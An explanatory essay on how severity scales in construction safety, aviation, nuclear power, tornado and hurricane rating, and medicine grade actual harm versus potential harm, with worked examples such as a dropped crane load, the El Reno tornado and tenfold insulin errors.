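# Rating actual consequences versus potential severity across hazard scales

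## What a severity scale can grade

A severity scale grades events by how bad they are. The scales used by regulators, hospitals, weather services and engineers differ in how they treat an event that ended well. Meteorologists rate a tornado on the Enhanced Fujita scale by the damage it did. Medical scales grade harm to patients, and some include categories for errors that caused none. In nuclear power, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale considers weakened defences as well as harm, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates the probability that an event would have led to an accident. In aviation, a method from a working group called ARMS starts from the accident that could have happened and the protection that remained. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System grades a software flaw before anyone has exploited it. *Open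 Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that definitions of AI incidents differ in the same way, with some requiring harm and others including events that could have caused it.

An invented case shows how much the choice matters. A crane drops its load on a pavement that is empty 90% of the time, holds one person 9% of the time and holds ten people (a queue for a bus, say) 1% of the time. The load would kill anyone beneath it, but this time the pavement is empty and nobody dies.

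| What the scale grades | Grade for the dropped load |
|---|---|
| Actual consequence | No deaths |
| Likeliest accident | One death |
| Worst credible outcome, if "credible" means a chance of at least 5% | One death |
| Worst credible outcome, if "credible" means a chance of at least 1% | Ten deaths |
| Expected deaths | 0.19 |

Actual consequence is the harm or damage an event caused, which an inspector can check by looking at the pavement. Every other row of the table concerns potential consequence, the harm the event could have caused had it developed differently. A rater can work that out only from a model of what else might have happened. Here the model consists of three percentages, which somebody would have to guess on a real site.

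The load will most likely hit nobody, so the rater has to exclude that outcome before identifying the most likely accident. That accident is one death, because nine out of ten times that anyone is on the pavement, only one person is there.

The worst credible outcome is the most severe outcome that the rater judges likely enough to take seriously. Its grade in the table is either one death or ten for the same crane, load and street, depending on the cut-off for likelihood. The likeliest accident also depends on a cut-off, though less obviously. If a rater disregards anything with a chance below 20%, no fatal cases remain and both grades fall to zero.

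Calculating expected deaths requires no cut-off. The rater multiplies each death toll by its probability and adds the results: 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.19. The ten-person case contributes 0.10 of that total, so a 5% cut-off for credibility excludes more than half of the expected deaths. But the calculation requires a probability for each case, while identifying a worst credible outcome requires only a judgement about whether each case meets the cut-off.

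### Where to put the cut-off, and severity against risk

Practitioners have not agreed on where to draw the line between credible and non-credible conditions. *Methods for Setting Safety Objectives*, guidance from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, treats a combination of extreme conditions as credible if it is not unreasonable to expect it within the operating life of the system. According to the guidance, no universal set of rules fixes the boundary, and deciding what is "credible" is partly subjective and requires expert judgement.

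The US Federal Aviation Administration lets its analysts ignore any effect of a hazard if the effect's probability is below 1 × 10⁻¹¹ (FAA, 2023). If that figure is per flight hour, like the other likelihoods in the FAA order, and aircraft fly the 10 million hours a year that the order assumes, the cut-off corresponds to one occurrence in 10,000 years. This excludes so little that a rater who graded hazards only by their worst outcome above the cut-off would probably give most of them the top grade. The FAA can use such a low cut-off because its analysts plot each effect by both likelihood and severity.

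Severity is how bad an outcome is, and risk combines severity with likelihood. Under the FAA's order, a single hazard can have several effects, each with its own severity. One or two deaths count as "hazardous" where no crewed aircraft is lost, and three or more count as "catastrophic". By analogy, the dropped load has a 9% chance of a hazardous effect and a 1% chance of a catastrophic one. Reporting either as the event's severity without its probability would be a mistake.

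Expected deaths therefore measure risk, but only the risk that remained once the load had started to fall. The risk of operating the crane also depends on how often it drops a load. At one drop every ten years, expected deaths are 0.019 a year.

EUROCONTROL's guidance also describes a way to choose the worst credible case by risk, without a cut-off. The method is meant for designing systems, but its arithmetic can also be used for grading past events. The assessor decides how often each kind of accident would be tolerable, divides that frequency by the chance that the hazard leads to the accident, and keeps the strictest limit. If a town would tolerate a one-death accident once in 1,000 years and a ten-death accident once in 100,000, dividing by their respective chances of 0.09 and 0.01 gives a limit of one dropped load every 90 years to protect the single pedestrian and one every 1,000 years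 to protect the queue. The queue sets the limit although it is the rarer case. The assessor still has to judge which frequencies are tolerable, but other people can see and dispute those choices.

### Near misses, precursors and barriers

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Investigating accidents and incidents*, a workbook for employers, in 2004. The workbook distinguishes accidents, which cause injury or ill health, from near misses, which cause no harm but could have. It also includes "undesired circumstances", which are conditions that could cause injury, such as untrained nurses handling heavy patients.

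A scale may rate a harmful event (a crane drops its load and kills a pedestrian), a harmless event (the load hits bare pavement) or a standing weakness that hasn't yet led to an event (the crane is still lifting with a worn brake). Actual consequence can rank harmful events against each other, but it rates every harmless event and every weakness as zero, however alarming. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide standing weaknesses into hazards and the "situations" that arise when a hazard meets the outside world. A worn brake is a hazard while the crane stands in a depot and becomes a situation once the crane is lifting over a street.

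Loosely defined, a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but caused little or none. With enough imagination, though, almost anything could have caused harm. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) gives a stricter test, which is that one more event would have completed the accident. The load on the empty pavement meets this test because it would have caused an accident if a pedestrian had been there.

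A precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a known sequence leading to an accident. If a brake slips for half a second and then holds, that is a precursor, and several more things would have to go wrong before anyone died. Precursors overlap with near misses, which a National Academy of Engineering note describes as particularly severe precursors. According to the academy's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), some organisations, including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reserve the word "precursor" for events above a set level of severity.

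Where an organisation sets that level affects what it learns. The academy's committee warned that a high threshold or a very exact definition can leave significant events unreported, especially ones nobody had anticipated, while a low threshold can swamp the system with false alarms. The committee thought a precise definition might be impossible for relatively new technologies. I think the word "known" is the weak point in the definition of a precursor, because other fields have not had the decades that engineers have had to work out how loads fall off cranes.

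A barrier is any equipment, procedure or human intervention that stops an event from developing into an accident. On the building site, a backup brake, a rule that closes the pavement during lifts and a signaller who shouts a warning are all barriers. Defence in depth means using several barriers in succession so that a single failure does not cause an accident.

Barriers make it possible to grade how close an event came to an accident, separately from how bad the accident would have been. Suppose that the backup brake fails one time in 100 and the pavement closure one time in 10. When the main brake fails, the chance that a load will fall on an open pavement is then one in 1,000. If the backup brake fails as well, the chance is one in ten. Both events may end without a scratch, and they are a hundredfold apart. (The multiplication assumes that the barriers fail independently. One careless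 maintenance firm looking after both brakes would spoil it.)

Luck can produce the same result as a barrier. The pavement may have been empty because the contractor had closed it, in which case a barrier worked, or because it was six in the morning, in which case every barrier had failed and only chance prevented harm. Greenwell, Knight and Strunk, in *Risk-based Classification of Incidents*, describe incidents as failures of a network of barriers, after which luck often decides whether a loss follows. A grade for closeness ought to treat a closed pavement more leniently than one that was empty by chance.

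Smith (2018) points out in *Event Risk Scoring*, an article for the risk consultancy DNV, that imagining how an event might have escalated is subjective, so scores can vary between users. Scoring the risk that an event will recur requires users to decide what counts as a similar event, because the identical event never recurs. DNV reviewed 26 scoring methods from rail, aviation, health care and other industries and found some that used each approach and others that scored only actual consequences.

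### What the rating is for

People rate events chiefly to inform the public, choose what to investigate, compile statistics and trigger legal duties. One rating often has to serve more than one of these purposes. New Zealand's rail regulator, NZTA, uses its severity rating to select events for investigation, show the industry which incidents concern it, and track overall safety.

The case for grading potential is strongest when the purpose is to choose what to investigate. An investigation is worthwhile if it prevents the next accident, and the causes of a dropped load are the same whether or not anyone was standing there. HSE tells employers to set the level of investigation by the worst potential consequence and the likelihood of recurrence, citing a scaffold collapse that injures nobody but could have killed. Investigating harmless events also has a practical advantage, since HSE observes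 that witnesses to them are more likely to be frank. A worker is more likely to admit turning the wrong valve, for example, if the boiling water missed everyone.

Greenwell and colleagues compared two aviation investigations to show what happens when loss sets the priority. In 1997 Korean Air flight 801 crashed into a hill in Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people aboard. The US board's investigation took 30 months and produced a 212-page report. In 1999 a faulty collision-avoidance system directed the pilot of a cargo jet over China to climb towards a British Airways Boeing 747 carrying 419 people, and the aircraft passed within 600 feet of each other. British Airways officials later said that the aircraft would probably have collided if their navigation had been more precise. The UK regulator's report was three pages long. Different agencies handled the two cases, and page counts are a crude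 measure of effort, but Greenwell and colleagues note that the US board's reports on incidents without loss tend to be about as short. One pair of cases can't establish how common the problem is, but it does show that a grade based on loss can give little priority to an event in which, on their account, all the barriers against a collision had already failed.

For statistics, the choice between actual and potential severity is less clear. Deaths are easy to define and hard to hide, so death counts compare well between places and years, but deaths are also rare. A site that dropped ten loads on the invented pavement would have a 35% chance (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times) of recording no deaths. Precursors are more common and can reveal a trend sooner, as the National Academy of Engineering argued, but a rise in reports may mean only that staff are more willing to report.

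Totals are hard to interpret when one grade mixes actual and potential harm. WA Health (2024), Western Australia's public health system, gives its top grade both to events that caused death or serious harm and to near misses that could have, so the number of top-grade events does not show how many patients were harmed. The *SAC Matrix* (2012) from New Zealand's Health Quality and Safety Commission rated harmful events on their actual outcome and near misses on their most likely potential outcome. Under that rule, the crane's load would get a lower grade if it bruised someone's foot than if it touched nobody.

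The same ambiguity matters more when the audience is the public. People who hear of an accident first want to know whether it hurt anyone, so a headline grade of "ten deaths" would mislead them if the pavement was empty. A grade of zero could also mislead them if they took it to mean the site was safe.

A legal duty needs a trigger that an employer can recognise quickly and a court can check afterwards, so actual outcomes suit it better than potential severity. In the United States, *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), gives employers eight hours to report an employee's death from a work-related incident and 24 hours to report the other outcomes in its title. Employers would not have to report the load on the empty pavement under this rule. They would not have to report a load that killed a passer-by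 either, because the rule covers only employees.

A reporting trigger can be both checkable and based on potential. In Britain, *The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013* list kinds of event that employers must report even if nobody is harmed, including the failure of any load-bearing part of lifting equipment. For an entry like this one, the legislator has judged the potential of a whole class of events in advance, and the site manager only has to recognise the class. The boundaries of the class are somewhat arbitrary. The entry leaves out lifting accessories, which HSE's *Dangerous occurrences* explains as items such as chains and slings. An employer must therefore report a load that falls because part of the crane's jib broke, but this entry does not apply if the same load falls in the same place because a sling snapped.

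A duty to report can also hinder learning. Wei and Heim give the example of a voluntary scheme in which companies report their own incidents directly to a regulator. The prospect of a fine would deter the reports needed for learning. They found that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare in practice, and suggest that a government wanting both may have to build two systems.

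## Tornadoes: a rating taken from the damage

The Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale rates tornadoes by wind speed, from EF0 (65 to 85 mph) to EF5 (above 200 mph), but surveyors from the National Weather Service, the US government's forecasting agency, infer that speed from the damage. *Where Have the EF5s Gone?* (Lyza, Brooks and Krocak, 2025) describes the method. The surveyors look along the track for any of 28 "damage indicators", which are kinds of building, tower, pole and tree. Each indicator has a list of degrees of damage, and each degree has an expected wind speed, with a range around it for weak or sturdy construction. For a family house swept off its foundation, for example, the surveyor starts from 200 mph and goes lower if the house was badly anchored. The highest estimate along the track normally determines the tornado's rating.

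The scale therefore rates actual consequences, but it doesn't count how many houses were ruined or how many people died. The tornado that hit Joplin, Missouri, in 2011 killed 161 people, according to *Kinetic Energy of Tornadoes in the United States*, while one near Enderlin, North Dakota, killed three in 2025. Both have the top rating, EF5.

A violent tornado usually gets a high rating only if it hits something sturdy. A barn collapses in winds far below 200 mph, and stronger winds leave much the same wreckage. Lyza and colleagues list just four indicators for which the expected wind speed reaches EF5: large shopping malls, buildings of 5 to 20 storeys, taller buildings, and institutional buildings such as hospitals. A tornado that stays over wheat fields will hit few of these buildings.

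The National Weather Service (2026) rates a tornado "EF-Unknown" if it hits nothing on the list of damage indicators. A tornado near Truman, Minnesota, got that label in April 2026 because "it didn't hit anything" (National Weather Service, 2026). The label at least keeps such tornadoes from being counted as weak. But a violent tornado that hits only a shed still gets a numerical rating based on the damage to that shed.

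### El Reno, 2013

On 31 May 2013, the widest tornado on record, 2.6 miles across, passed just south of El Reno, Oklahoma. According to the National Weather Service, it killed eight people, all in vehicles. A University of Oklahoma mobile radar measured winds of at least 295 mph very close to the ground, more than 90 mph above the threshold for EF5.

Those winds were in small vortices circling inside the tornado, and the agency concluded that none of the most intense ones had hit a structure. The worst damage its surveyors found was to steel-framed buildings, power-line poles and houses whose walls had collapsed, and this damage supported a rating of EF3. One of the vortices hit a car and killed the three storm researchers inside, but cars are not among the 28 indicators.

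The local office had announced a preliminary EF5 rating on 4 June (Global News, 2013), but headquarters rejected it. The agency accepted that the radar measurements were reliable, but its policy was to rate tornadoes from damage on the ground. National Geographic gives two reasons for that policy. Researchers did not know how winds change with height inside a tornado, so a radar reading from above the rooftops might not match the wind hitting the buildings below. And radars capture only a very small fraction of tornadoes, so using them for only some ratings would make the records inconsistent.

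Two years earlier, the agency had used radar data, together with damage to an oil rig, to rate a tornado that struck the El Reno area on 24 May 2011 as EF5, although no standard indicator reached EF5. Lyza and colleagues note that the agency's guidance now forbids using mobile radar in a final rating. The two El Reno tornadoes are rated two categories apart partly because one hit an oil rig and partly because the agency applied a different rule.

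In MPR News' *Okla. tornado widest on record, rare EF5* (2013), Rick Smith of the agency's Norman office said that the 2013 tornado would have swept any house off its foundation where the winds peaked, though he called this speculation. His judgement about potential consequence is fairly safe, since it only requires imagining a house in a field. Grading the whole event by its potential would be harder, because the rater would have to decide whether a track through the suburbs of Oklahoma City was also credible, and how many people would have been at home.

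### How far damage ratings fall below radar

El Reno was an extreme case, but damage-based ratings often understate a tornado's strength. In *Supercell tornadoes are much stronger and wider than damage-based ratings indicate*, Wurman, Kosiba and colleagues (2021) analysed 120 tornadoes that truck-mounted radars measured between 1995 and 2006, mostly on the US Plains. All came from supercells, the rotating thunderstorms that produce the most intense tornadoes. They could match 82 of the tornadoes with official ratings, which averaged 1.5 categories below the radar measurements, a difference of about 20 metres per second (45 mph) in wind speed.

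Some of that gap arose because the National Weather Service rated certain rural tornadoes EF0 by default when nobody had formally examined the damage. This may explain why a small tornado in Nebraska in 2004 was officially rated EF0 even though radar measured winds in the EF4 range. But when Wurman and colleagues looked only at the 45 tornadoes officially rated EF1 or higher, the gap still averaged 1.2 categories.

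Rating tornadoes by damage greatly lowers the count of violent ones. Radar measurements showed that between 20% and 25% of the tornadoes had winds capable of EF4 or EF5 damage, but official ratings put only 7% of the 82 individually matched tornadoes in those categories. Because the radar crews chased the most promising storms, their results can't be fairly compared with the official share for all tornadoes in the same region and period, which was only 1%.

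Ratings may be too low in towns as well as in empty fields, because the wind speeds that the scale assigns to each degree of damage may be too low. Researchers at the National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL), a US government laboratory, compared radar and damage estimates of wind speed for 105 tornadoes from 2011 to 2023, across varied landscapes. NSSL's *How fast are the fastest winds on Earth?* reports that the radar estimates were frequently higher, and that the difference grew with the tornado's intensity. Lyza, who also led this study, and colleagues conclude that the scale probably underestimates the winds of strong tornadoes whatever kind of building they hit.

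There is also some evidence that a lack of structures to damage can affect wind estimates within a single tornado's track. *Evaluating the Viability of Surface Marks to Estimate Tornado Winds* compared damage with ground marks left by a tornado at Washington, Illinois. Further along the track, the damage survey gave much lower wind speeds than the marks did, possibly because the tornado had hit few structures there. The comparison covers only one tornado and uses an experimental method, so it can't show how much of the general gap comes from open country.

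The main uncertainty is the height of the radar readings. The NSSL team used readings from up to 500 feet above the ground, while most damage happens in the lowest 30 feet. Wurman and colleagues think their own readings are representative or even too low, because the limited evidence suggests that tornado winds stay constant or weaken slightly with height above the lowest 5 to 10 metres. If they are wrong, the gap is smaller than it looks. The two explanations for the gap also call for different remedies. Engineers can correct the table if its wind speeds are too low, but a corrected table would not help surveyors where there is no damage to assess.

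### Twelve years without an EF5

After a tornado struck Moore, Oklahoma, in May 2013, no American tornado was rated EF5 for 12 years, the longest such gap in a record going back to 1880. Lyza and colleagues asked whether this could be chance. Between 1880 and 2013, 56% of years had no tornado in the top category. If years are independent, the probability of ten such years in a row, like those from 2014 to 2023, is 0.56^10, or about 0.3%.

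That figure slightly overstates the case because it applies to a decade chosen in advance. On the same assumptions, the chance of a ten-year gap somewhere between 1880 and 2023 is about one in six. The change in the rules that Lyza and colleagues identify is stronger evidence.

Under the original Fujita scale, a tornado that swept a well-built house off its foundation was an F5. Under the Enhanced Fujita scale, which replaced it in 2007, the expected wind speed for that damage is 200 mph, and EF5 starts at 201. The committee that designed the new scale first calculated a threshold of 200 mph, then rounded the top of each category to a multiple of five. Under a strict reading, a tornado that destroys a house rates EF5 only if the house was built better than the building code required. Surveyors applied this rule fairly loosely in the early years and more strictly later.

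Lyza and colleagues tested the explanation by counting EF4 tornadoes with estimated winds of 190 mph or more as EF5s. From 1973 to early 2007, 0.16% of tornadoes rated F1 or higher were F5s. With the lower threshold, the share from 2007 to 2022 is 0.27%, which is too high. It falls to 0.17%, a good match, but only when the April 2011 outbreak, the most violent three days of the period, is left out.

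The gap in EF5 ratings ended with the Enderlin tornado of 20 June 2025. The National Weather Service first rated it EF3 and took more than three months to raise the rating to EF5. The tornado had derailed 33 rail cars, and Western University's *CSSL/NTP assists NWS with rating historic EF5 tornado in US* (2025) explains how engineers used them to rate it. Earlier research at the university, which is in Canada, had found that throwing a large, compact object more than 50 metres generally takes EF5 winds. At Enderlin, an empty tanker car weighing about 72,000 pounds landed 145 metres from the track.

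The National Weather Service's *Enderlin Tornado #1 Upgraded to EF-5* (2025) put the peak wind above 210 mph. The tornado also swept a farmstead clean, but poor anchoring limited the rating surveyors could give that damage. If the train it hit had passed through an hour earlier, the tornado would probably have received a lower rating, even though its winds would have been the same.

Better forensic methods like this one make individual ratings more accurate but harder to compare with older ones. A joint group from the American Society of Civil Engineers and the American Meteorological Society has been revising the scale. NSSL researchers have given the group their findings, according to NSSL's *Where Have All the EF5 Tornadoes Gone?*.

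### Hurricanes: rating the wind itself

The Saffir-Simpson scale, which the US National Hurricane Center uses, grades a hurricane by its maximum sustained wind, from Category 1 (74 to 95 mph) to Category 5 (157 mph or more). The category doesn't depend on what the hurricane hits, so a Category 5 that dissipates over the open Atlantic stays in the records as a Category 5. Meteorologists can rate hurricanes by wind speed because the storms last for days and aircraft can fly instruments into them, while a tornado may be gone in ten minutes. They can also announce the category before landfall, when people are still deciding whether to leave.

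Wind speed indicates only how much damage a storm's wind could do. Hurricane Katrina came ashore in Louisiana in August 2005 as a Category 3, with winds of about 125 mph, and killed about 1,400 people. Hurricane Michael hit Florida in 2018 as a Category 5 and killed fewer than 100.

Water caused much of the difference. Katrina had been a Category 5 over the Gulf of Mexico the day before, and its unusually wide wind field pushed a surge of up to 28 feet onto the Mississippi coast. Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, and about 80% of the city flooded after floodwalls failed, some before the water reached their tops. Less than a day before landfall, the mayor had ordered everyone to leave, but many residents had no car. Michael's strongest winds hit a much less populated stretch of coast.

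The Saffir-Simpson categories included typical surge heights until 2010, when the National Hurricane Center dropped them because surge also depends on the storm's size and the shape of the seabed. This made the scale more accurate about wind but left it with no information about the water that killed most of Katrina's victims. Yanez (2026), in *Should hurricanes be rated differently?*, called for an update to the hurricane scale like the one made to the tornado scale.

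A wind rating would fix the problem at El Reno by putting that tornado in the top category. But Katrina shows that potential consequences depend on more than a hazard's strength. To grade the harm a storm could do, a rater would also need to know who lived in its path, how well they had prepared, and what besides wind could kill them.

### Long records and biased ones

The best argument for rating tornadoes by damage is that they leave evidence almost everywhere people live. The United States has about 1,000 tornadoes a year, so the 120 that Wurman and colleagues analysed with radar were roughly 1% of the total over their study period. Damage can also be used to rate past tornadoes that no radar measured, such as those of 1925. Official records start in 1950, and the tornado historian Thomas Grazulis used old documents to estimate ratings back to about 1880.

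The record is less consistent than its length suggests. Lyza and colleagues divide it into four periods with different rating methods, including one in which students assigned most of the initial ratings from historical documents. The way raters treated houses changed again in 2007. A count of top-rated tornadoes by decade therefore reflects changes in rating practice as well as the weather, even though rating by damage alone was supposed to be consistent.

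The more serious objection is that a damage rating depends on both the strength of the tornado and what stood in its path. That is acceptable in a record of destruction, but it biases any estimate of the hazard. For example, an engineer who consults the ratings before designing a hospital in a farming county will find few violent tornadoes, partly because there were few large buildings for tornadoes to damage. Wurman and colleagues argue that hazard maps should account for the stronger winds and that building standards may need to rise.

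The bias also varies by region. Wurman and colleagues expect ratings to be more accurate in the Southeast than on the Plains, because the Southeast has more buildings to damage. Average ratings could also rise over time, even if the winds stay the same, as suburbs spread over farmland and more tornadoes hit houses.

The objection seems right to me for hazard statistics, but it isn't a reason to abandon damage surveys, which remain the only evidence for most tornadoes. A sensible compromise is to keep the damage rating and record the measured wind speed next to it where one exists. The National Weather Service's account of El Reno does this, giving both the EF3 rating and the 295 mph wind. But a count of violent tornadoes based on official ratings will still leave out El Reno.

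## Medicine: harm to the patient, and errors that did none

The medication error index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a US body, has nine categories. Four of them are for errors that hurt nobody, whereas a tornado that hits nothing gets a single label, EF-Unknown. The table paraphrases all nine categories (NCC MERP, 2022).

| Category | What happened |
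|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error, but nobody made one |
| B | Somebody made an error, but it did not reach the patient |
| C | The error reached the patient and did no harm |
| D | The error reached the patient, who needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that put the patient in hospital or prolonged the stay |
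| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive, such as resuscitation |
| I | Death |

NCC MERP said in a 2022 notice that it adopted the index to classify errors by the severity of their outcome. Categories E to I do this, although their order is debatable. For example, an antibiotic error that leaves a patient permanently deaf is category G, while an error that stops a patient's breathing is category H, even if the patient recovers fully after ten minutes of ventilation.

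Errors in categories A to D harm nobody, so the index mostly separates them by how far the error got. Two lookalike vials stored side by side are category A. If a nurse picks up the wrong vial and a colleague notices before the patient receives the drug, the error is category B. If the patient receives it, the error is at least category C. A forgotten dose can't be category B, because the council counts an omission as reaching the patient.

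The same prescribing mistake can fall into different categories depending on what happens next. Suppose a doctor means to prescribe 5 units of insulin and writes "5U", with a U that looks like a zero. Fifty units could kill the patient by lowering their blood sugar too far. The mistake is category B if the pharmacist catches it, or if the nurse catches it at the bedside with the syringe ready. If the nurse injects all 50 units but the patient's blood sugar was so high that they do no harm, it is category C, or D if the patient needed hourly blood tests to make sure. If the patient dies, it is category I.

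The two errors share a category, although the second came much closer to harming the patient. If pharmacists miss one such order in 20 and nurses miss one in five, the order has a 1% chance of reaching the patient when the doctor signs it and a 20% chance once the pharmacist has missed it. The index records that a check stopped the error, but not how many checks remained.

### The Safety Assessment Code

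The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, developed a score that also covers what could have happened. The VA uses this score, the Safety Assessment Code (SAC), which combines severity with probability, to decide which events need a full investigation. *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*, a guide from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit, reprints the SAC matrix from the VA's 2008 handbook.

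| Probability | Catastrophic | Major | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (several times a year) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Occasional (several times in 1 to 2 years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncommon (sometime in 2 to 5 years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remote (sometime in 5 to 30 years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For patients, "catastrophic" means death or a major permanent loss of function, "major" includes lesser permanent damage, "moderate" means a longer stay or more care for one or two people, and "minor" means none of these. A score of 3 requires a root cause analysis, which investigates why the event happened and how to prevent another. IHI recommends a team of four to six people and considers a review longer than 45 days a warning sign.

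Probability has no effect on the score in the catastrophic and minor columns, and in the other two it matters only whether the event is frequent. According to the guide, this design limits the effect of raters' guesses about probability, usually the most subjective part of the exercise. But it makes the choice of severity column more important.

For a near miss, which the VA calls a close call, the handbook tells staff to choose the column by imagining a reasonable "worst case". Two of the guide's examples show how much depends on the word "reasonable". In one, a patient slides off a shower chair and hits his face, hip and shoulder, but X-rays show no fractures. The rater knows of similar falls and decides that this one could have been lethal, so it scores 3. In the other, a cleaner finds poisonous pot plants in a children's waiting room. The rater excludes death because fatal poisonings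 are extremely rare, calls the potential harm moderate, and arrives at a score of 1. If the rater had accepted death as a reasonable worst case, the plants would have scored 3 even at the lowest probability. (The hospital removed them anyway.)

The insulin order scores 3 if the pharmacist catches it, since death is a reasonable worst case for a tenfold overdose. If the patient receives the drug, the score depends on which part of the handbook the rater follows. According to the text, staff should rate an actual adverse event on the patient's actual condition, but according to the worked examples, they should use the actual or potential severity, whichever is worse.

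| How the insulin error ended | NCC MERP | SAC, by the handbook's text | SAC, by the worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist catches it | B | 3 | 3 |
| Nurse catches it at the bedside | B | 3 | 3 |
| Patient receives it, without effect | C or D | 1 or 3 | 3 |
| Patient falls ill and stays an extra night | F | 1 or 2 | 3 |
| Patient dies | I | 3 | 3 |

Under the handbook's text, an overdose that keeps the patient in hospital an extra night scores lower than one that never left the pharmacy. The harmless injection could score 1 or 3, depending on whether the rater calls it an adverse event or a close call. The worked examples avoid both problems but give the same score to a death and a good catch. The Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency, keeps the handbook's rule in its guidance, *Safety assessment code matrix*.

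Like HSE, IHI recommends choosing investigations by risk rather than by harm alone. According to the guide, close calls are 10 to 300 times as common as the harmful events they precede. The main practical objection to investigating close calls is their frequency, since no hospital could assemble a team for each one.

The VA responded by letting hospitals analyse some common kinds of event in batches. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration’s National Patient Safety Program* (2009) lists four: falls, adverse drug events, missing patients, and actual or attempted suicides. Since 2000, staff had submitted more than 400,000 events for batch review and 154,000 other safety reports or close calls, and had carried out more than 10,000 root cause analyses, about one for every 55 reports. A caught insulin error might therefore score 3 and still end up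 in an annual batch, while a fatal one would be a strong candidate for its own investigation. Actual harm can affect how closely staff examine an event even when it doesn't affect the score.

In 2023 the VA replaced its handbook with a directive. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvement in the Patient Safety Program* (2024) reports that each facility must complete at least eight safety analyses a year. These can include batch reviews and assessments of risks that have not yet caused an event. A hospital with few serious injuries must therefore still meet the minimum.

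### How well raters agree

Grading potential harm requires raters to agree about something that didn't happen. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance can be large. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, family doctors reviewing 3,447 cases agreed 92.9% of the time on whether there had been avoidable harm, yet kappa was only 0.12. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement. Chance agreement can be this high when nearly all the answers are "no". Because kappa depends on how common each answer is, values from different studies are only roughly comparable.

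The most useful comparison has the same people judge the same events. In *Inter- and intra-rater reliability for classification of medication related events*, Kunac, Reith and colleagues had three health professionals review suspected medication problems among children in hospital. Agreement (kappa) was 0.73 on whether a drug had injured the child, but 0.20 on whether an event was a potential injury. The second estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.40), and it concerns recognising potential harm rather than grading it.

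The reviewers also graded the seriousness of both kinds of event on a seven-point scale. Kappa for those grades ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, and rose to 0.50 when the researchers reduced the scale to "serious" and "not serious".

Raters agree fairly well when using the NCC MERP index. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) reports a kappa of 0.61 among 101 users of an American error-reporting system who sorted 27 written scenarios into the index's nine categories. Merging the nine categories into six raised kappa to 0.74, which suggests that some of the disagreement was between neighbouring categories. Giving raters a flowchart-like algorithm, on paper or on a computer, made no difference.

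Raters can disagree even about the severity of actual harm. *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events* tested a US federal health agency's Harm Scale by having nine clinicians each rate the same 400 cases. Overall kappa was 0.51, with the most agreement on deaths and the least on mild harm. More experienced raters were not consistently more reliable.

Williams and Ashcroft (2009), in *Medication errors*, asked 40 staff at an English hospital to rate nine scenarios twice on the national severity scale of the time. Nurses and pharmacy technicians gave higher ratings than doctors and pharmacists, and individuals changed their ratings between the two occasions. The summary of results doesn't report a kappa.

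In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, by contrast, three pharmacists agreed closely when they rated the potential severity of prescribing errors in children. They had detailed guidelines, practised on the same records and met to discuss their differences. Kappa was at least 0.76 before they started collecting data and 1.0 a year later. The researchers used the most experienced pharmacist as the standard, so the result shows that colleagues can learn to apply one person's judgement consistently, but not that this judgement was right about what the errors would have done.

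People without this kind of preparation probably find potential harm harder to rate than actual harm. A hospital that wants to rate potential harm can train a small group of raters or use a coarser scale. It could also hide the outcome from the raters, since experiments on outcome bias suggest that knowing how an event ended affects how people judge it.

### Never events

A list of event types removes most of the need for severity ratings. England's National Health Service (NHS) keeps a list of "never events", which it regards as wholly preventable because national guidance provides strong barriers against them. They include surgery on the wrong part of the body and instruments left inside a patient. Each type must be able to cause serious harm or death, but an event counts even if the patient was unharmed. Britain's list of dangerous occurrences at work follows the same principle.

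The English list of never events includes a tenfold overdose of insulin that a patient receives because somebody abbreviated the word "units". An overdose that has no effect is therefore a never event, just like a fatal one. An order that a nurse catches is not, because the patient never receives the drug. A tenfold overdose caused by a misplaced decimal point doesn't fit the entry either, although it is just as dangerous.

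The VA's matrix also contains a list of this kind. Raters are to consider catastrophic any adverse event that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, defines as a reviewable "sentinel event". New Zealand has had an "always report and review" list alongside its severity ratings (Health Quality & Safety Commission, *Severity Assessment Code (SAC) examples 2019–20*, 2019).

Critics of the English list object mainly to the word "never". Hospitals report several hundred of these events a year, which casts doubt on the claim that strong barriers exist. In 2021 the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, then England's national investigator, argued that some types of event on the list had no such barriers and should be removed. NHS England consulted in 2024 on whether to reform the framework or abandon it.

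The criticism is fair when applied to the name. Calling a swab left in a patient a "never event" implies that somebody must have ignored a rule, which could make staff less willing to report it. But the incident deserves attention whether or not anyone could have been certain of preventing it.

### Choosing investigations by what they can teach

Before 2022, English hospitals followed the Serious Incident Framework. Its definition of a serious incident covered events with great potential for learning as well as those with severe consequences. But *Closing investigations* notes that the detailed criteria, which ran to almost two pages, focused on harmful outcomes such as avoidable death and injury. A hospital that followed them closely would investigate the fatal insulin overdose and could easily pass over the one the nurse caught.

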